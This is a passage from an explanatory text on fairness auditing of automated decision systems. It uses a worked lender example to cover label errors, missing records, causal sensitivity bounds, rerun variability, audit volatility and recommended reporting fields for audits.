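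Their test covers only sampling error, so the auditor has to apply it to the smallest corrected gap. If she accepts the lender's labels as recorded, the lower bound is 7.6 points and the system fails. If up to 20% of group B's repayers may have been misrecorded, the audit doesn't establish a gap. She could still report a violation if she showed that the clerk misrecorded no more than about 6% of them, and she could still report the direction of the gap if she showed that the share was no more than about 15%.

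Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive screening tests for early warnings. When the gap is exactly at the tolerance, their certification test wrongly declares a violation 5% of the time in large samples, while the most sensitive screening test does so 12.6% of the time with the settings used in their simulations. They warn against treating a screening alert as proof of a violation. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) had already separated certification from flagging.

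*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* shows why the interval has to account for more than sampling error. Anterior set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the racial gap in error rates and found an interval of −4.8 to +3.7. Under its rule, an interval inside the tolerance means no meaningful disparity, but it called the result inconclusive, partly because adjusted intervals extended just past the tolerance. A stronger reason to call it inconclusive is that the interval reflected only sampling error among the 13% of cases with a recorded race.

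### Faults that cancel or compound

An auditor who finds two faults can't simply add their effects. Suppose the clerk misrecorded 20% of group B's repayers, and the lender then lost the files of 150 of the 360 approved people recorded as defaulters. The two errors cancel, so the measured false-positive rate of 210 / 1,050, or 20%, is correct.

Fixing only one of these faults makes the result worse. If the lender finds the lost files, the rate rises back to 30%. If the auditor instead corrects the labels using the clerk's known error rate, the rate falls to 6% and group B appears to have a 14-point gap in the other direction.

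She can avoid this by undoing the faults in reverse order. The files disappeared after the clerk labeled them, so she first weights the remaining 210 files to represent 360 and then corrects the labels. This gives the true rate of 20%.

Faults can also reinforce each other. Suppose the lender had instead lost a quarter of the files of refused people recorded as defaulters. That loss alone would raise group B's false-positive rate from 20% to 25%, and the clerk's errors alone raise it to 30%. Together they raise it to 360 / 990, or 36.4%. This is a rise of 16.4 points, while the separate effects add up to 15. The loss multiplies the odds of approval among recorded defaulters by 1.33, whatever those odds were, so it adds more percentage points once the label errors have raised the rate.

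When neither fault has a known size, the auditor has to vary both together. Starting from the measured rate of 30%, the possibilities include:

| Assumed fault in group B | Corrected false-positive rate | Corrected gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 10 points |
| 20% of repayers recorded as defaulters | 20% | 0 points |
| A quarter of refused recorded defaulters lost from the file | 24.3% | 4.3 points |
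| Both | 15.6% | −4.4 points |

Adding the two separate corrections would have given −5.7 points.

### Causal sensitivity analysis

With several faults and few assumptions, there are too many combinations to work through by hand. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate the search. Their method needs only the group label, the recorded outcome and the prediction for each person. It works as follows:

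1. Draw a causal diagram of how the records came to differ from the facts. For example, arrows from a person's group and true outcome to the recorded outcome mean that both can affect whether the record is right.
2. Set a limit on each fault, such as at most 5% wrong labels and at most 5% of the population missing from the file.
3. Add anything else that is known, for instance that nobody recorded a defaulter as a repayer.
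4. Have a computer find the smallest and largest gap that fit the diagram, the limits and the recorded frequencies. If the program stops early, the bounds may be wider than necessary but are still valid.
5. Repeat with other limits to see when the result stops being informative.

The researchers covered three problems: wrong or ill-chosen outcome labels, people missing from the data, and other decisions by the same organization that affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes people in that group less likely to repay. The researchers judged that every benchmark dataset they reviewed had at least one of these problems and that about 60% had all three.

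They trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. The largest possible gap was the maximum value of the measure. Such small faults can have this effect because the method can place all the errors where they do the most damage. In the lender's file, 5% wrong labels would be 500 people. If they could be anyone, the gap in false-positive rates could be anywhere from −23 to +31 points, even with nobody missing.

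This is a worst case, and an auditor who stopped there would end most audits with the third verdict. She needs assumptions to narrow the bounds, and those assumptions can be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the earlier bounds for COMPAS, which allow for some reoffenders escaping arrest. They then assumed that, within each group, a reoffender's chance of escaping arrest does not depend on the score. This narrowed the range for the false-negative rate to a single number, the recorded rate. They warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and advise starting the analysis with few assumptions and then adding others to see which ones most affect the result.

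The lender's range depends on a similar assumption, that the clerk's mistakes were unrelated to the system's prediction. If he could have misrecorded any 200 of group B's 1,000 repayers, the corrected gap lies between −4 and +16 points instead of between 0 and 10.

Across the benchmark datasets, selection-rate gaps were the least sensitive to these faults, and gaps in predictive values were the most sensitive. This doesn't contradict the earlier case for predictive values, which assumed equal label error rates unrelated to the predictions, whereas the worst case allows any pattern of errors. Combining wrong labels with missing people produced ranges for error-rate gaps that roughly equaled the sum of the separate ranges. For predictive values, the combined range was smaller than the sum.

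The method has three limitations. It treats the recorded frequencies as exact, so the auditor still has to account for sampling error. The study didn't cover incorrect group labels. The bounds are valid only if the causal diagram is correct.

### How much the result changes on a rerun

Some audits recommend one of several versions of a system. If the recommendation changes when group labels are missing, the missing labels aren't necessarily the cause, because repeating the audit with complete labels might also have changed it. Tomar measured changes in the recommendation under both conditions.

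The benchmark used American census data for four prediction tasks: income, employment, public health coverage and residential mobility. Each task was run on 28 splits of the data by year or state, with five random seeds per split, giving 560 combinations that Tomar calls clusters. In each cluster, an automated audit compared five candidates: an unmodified model, three models with altered training data, and one that set separate decision thresholds for each group to equalize error rates. The audit picked a winner under each of four criteria.

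Tomar then hid group labels in ten settings. In seven, a random 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 0% of the labels remained. In the other three, people outside the largest combination of race and sex were less likely to keep their labels.

| Comparison | Recommended method changed |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the ten settings with hidden labels | 37.3% |
| 80% of labels kept, at random | 20.1% |
| 10% kept, at random | 42.2% |
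| 10% kept, fewer outside the largest group | 44.6% |
| No labels kept | 60.2% |
| No labels kept, counting identical models as one | 43.7% |
| Complete labels, audit rerun with another seed | 53.8% |

Only the setting without any group labels exceeded the rerun baseline, and that result was an artifact. In that setting, two of the methods produce exactly the same model as no modification, and the audit broke the tie alphabetically, so the name it recommended often changed even though the model stayed the same.

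Tomar kept the group labels for measuring the gaps and choosing the winner, so the benchmark doesn't show how far missing labels distort a measured gap, or that missing labels are harmless. Each rerun for the baseline drew new rows of data as well as new random numbers, while the comparisons with hidden labels kept the same rows. If the reruns had also kept the same rows, the baseline would have been lower, and some of the settings might have exceeded it.

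Even at baseline, with complete labels, the recommendation changed in more than half of reruns, so it isn't much use. Many of the candidates were nearly tied. Only 18.1% of the comparisons with hidden labels involved a change of method in which each audit's winner led by at least one point.

Tomar also examined which combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy, but to assess the model with separate thresholds, not the effect of missing labels. In the flagged cases, this model had narrowed a gap by race or sex but lowered the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup. In 73.4% of these cases, the worst-off subgroup differed from the one under the unmodified model. But two runs of the unmodified model with complete labels disagreed about which subgroup was worst off 58.4% of the time, so only 15 percentage points of the change exceed the ordinary variation between runs. An auditor who names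 the worst-off subgroup after a single run may well name a different one after the next.

When the lender's auditor uses stored predictions, she cannot retrain the model. She can still repeat the steps that involve chance, such as drawing the sample or filling in missing values, and report how often her verdict changes.

### Audit volatility

Some audits compare individuals instead of groups, checking whether similar people get similar predictions. The usual measure compares each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbors, the people with the most similar inputs, and averages the agreement. A small error in someone's income can change who counts as a neighbor, which can change the result even if every prediction stays the same.

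*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) defines audit volatility as the expected size of the change in scores when the inputs contain random errors. To estimate it, an auditor adds plausible random errors to the inputs many times, recomputes each person's score, and averages the absolute changes.

The theory gives a condition under which nothing changes. Suppose errors move each record by a distance of at most ε. The distance between two records can then change by at most 2ε. The farthest neighbor may move away by that much while the nearest outsider moves closer by the same amount, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 4ε. If the margin was larger than 4ε to begin with, the person keeps the same neighbors and the same score. Otherwise, for scores between 0 and 1,

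volatility ≤ expected number of neighbors lost or gained / number of neighbors

With ten neighbors and one swap, the limit is 2/10, because the swap counts as one loss and one gain. This limit is loose, since the score can change by only 1/10.

Maity tested this on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets with ten neighbors and 30 rounds of random errors. Neighborhoods changed most in COMPAS. Volatility stayed well below the limit in all three datasets and was lower when the score used the median neighbor instead of the worst one.

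The method lets an auditor measure how much input errors affect this kind of audit, but it assumes that the errors are small and the predictions are fixed. A wrong category is a large error. In the usual coding, with one yes/no column per category, it moves a record by about 1.4, compared with the ε of 0.05 in one of the experiments. The theory also doesn't apply to gaps between groups.

### Nine reporting fields

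Tomar proposes that every audit report should contain nine items:

| Field | What the report should state | Mistake it helps a reader avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Candidate set | Every version of the system that the audit could have recommended | Blaming missing labels for a result that depends on the choice of candidates |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The selection rule, including the permitted loss of accuracy and the tie-breaker | Accepting a recommendation without knowing what it optimizes |
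| 3. Equivalence class | Which candidates make identical predictions | Treating a new name as a new model |
| 4. Seed floor | How often the result changes on a rerun with complete labels | Mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of missing labels |
| 5. Realized availability | The share of group labels available and the number of people without one | Assuming that the labels were complete |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups, and in which | Assuming that all groups lost labels equally |
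| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, next to those for each alone | Missing harm to a subgroup behind an improvement by race or sex |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy of any group, next to the accuracy for everyone | Mistaking a loss for everyone for harm to one group |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which subgroup is worst off, and how often that changes on a rerun | Treating a shifting result as a stable one |

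The eighth field matters because a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In the benchmark, the model with separate thresholds lost 13.3 points of accuracy, both overall and for the worst-off subgroup.

The first three fields apply only to audits used to choose between systems. The others take little work, since they need at most one rerun and some calculations on labels the organization already has. Tomar notes that New York's rules already require much of fields 5, 7 and 8, and that no existing standard seems to cover fields 3, 4 and 9.

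The list is incomplete for an audit that measures a gap. It has no fields for wrong outcome labels or people left out of the file, so the report should add the assumed label error rates for each group, the source of those rates, and a description of the population. The report should also include the combined interval and the tolerance. Tomar hasn't yet tested the fields with regulators or other readers.

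### A model results paragraph

For the lender, the main result could read:

Among borrowers recorded as defaulters, the system would have approved 360 of 1,200 in group B (30%) and 800 of 4,000 in group A (20%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender may have recorded some repaid loans in group B as defaults. If this happened to up to 20% of them, regardless of the system's prediction, the true gap is between 0 and 10 points, or between −3 and +12 with sampling error (95% confidence). The audit therefore doesn't establish that the system treats the groups differently, but it also can't rule out a gap above the 5-point tolerance that the auditor set in advance. The gap would exceed the tolerance if the lender misrecorded no more than about 6% of group B's repaid loans. If the errors could depend on the prediction, the true gap could be between −4 and +16 points before sampling error. All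 10,000 borrowers had a recorded group, prediction and outcome. The results don't cover people the lender refused. Checking the bank statements of 400 borrowers in group B would narrow the −3 to +12 interval from about 15 points wide to about 7.

The paragraph gives the counts first, so a reader can repeat the calculation, and also names the evidence that would settle the question. If the check showed that the clerk had misrecorded 20% of repayers, the new interval would run from about −4 to +4 points, and the auditor could report parity within the tolerance.

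### Signs of skipped steps

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 hiring-tool audits that employers and vendors had published under New York's law by November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without.

The researchers calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. In this worst case, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The worst-case figure was 28% if the applicants with missing information had the same mix of groups as the others.

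A reader can often spot problems without access to the data:

- The groups add up to fewer people than the tool assessed, and the report doesn't explain the difference.
- The figures contradict each other. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the denominator is the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
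- The data don't come from real use of the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and some audits filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every large group an impact ratio close to 1, however the tool behaves.
- Different employers publish identical results. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a report may contain little or nothing about the employer that published it.
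- The tool "passed", but the report gives no tolerance or interval. One auditor passed tools even though most applicants' demographic information was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.
- The report treats "no significant difference" as parity and doesn't give the smallest gap it could have detected.
- The auditor corrected the labels with one error rate for all groups, or chose the range of error rates after seeing which range would preserve the finding. A dated audit plan is the best evidence against the second.
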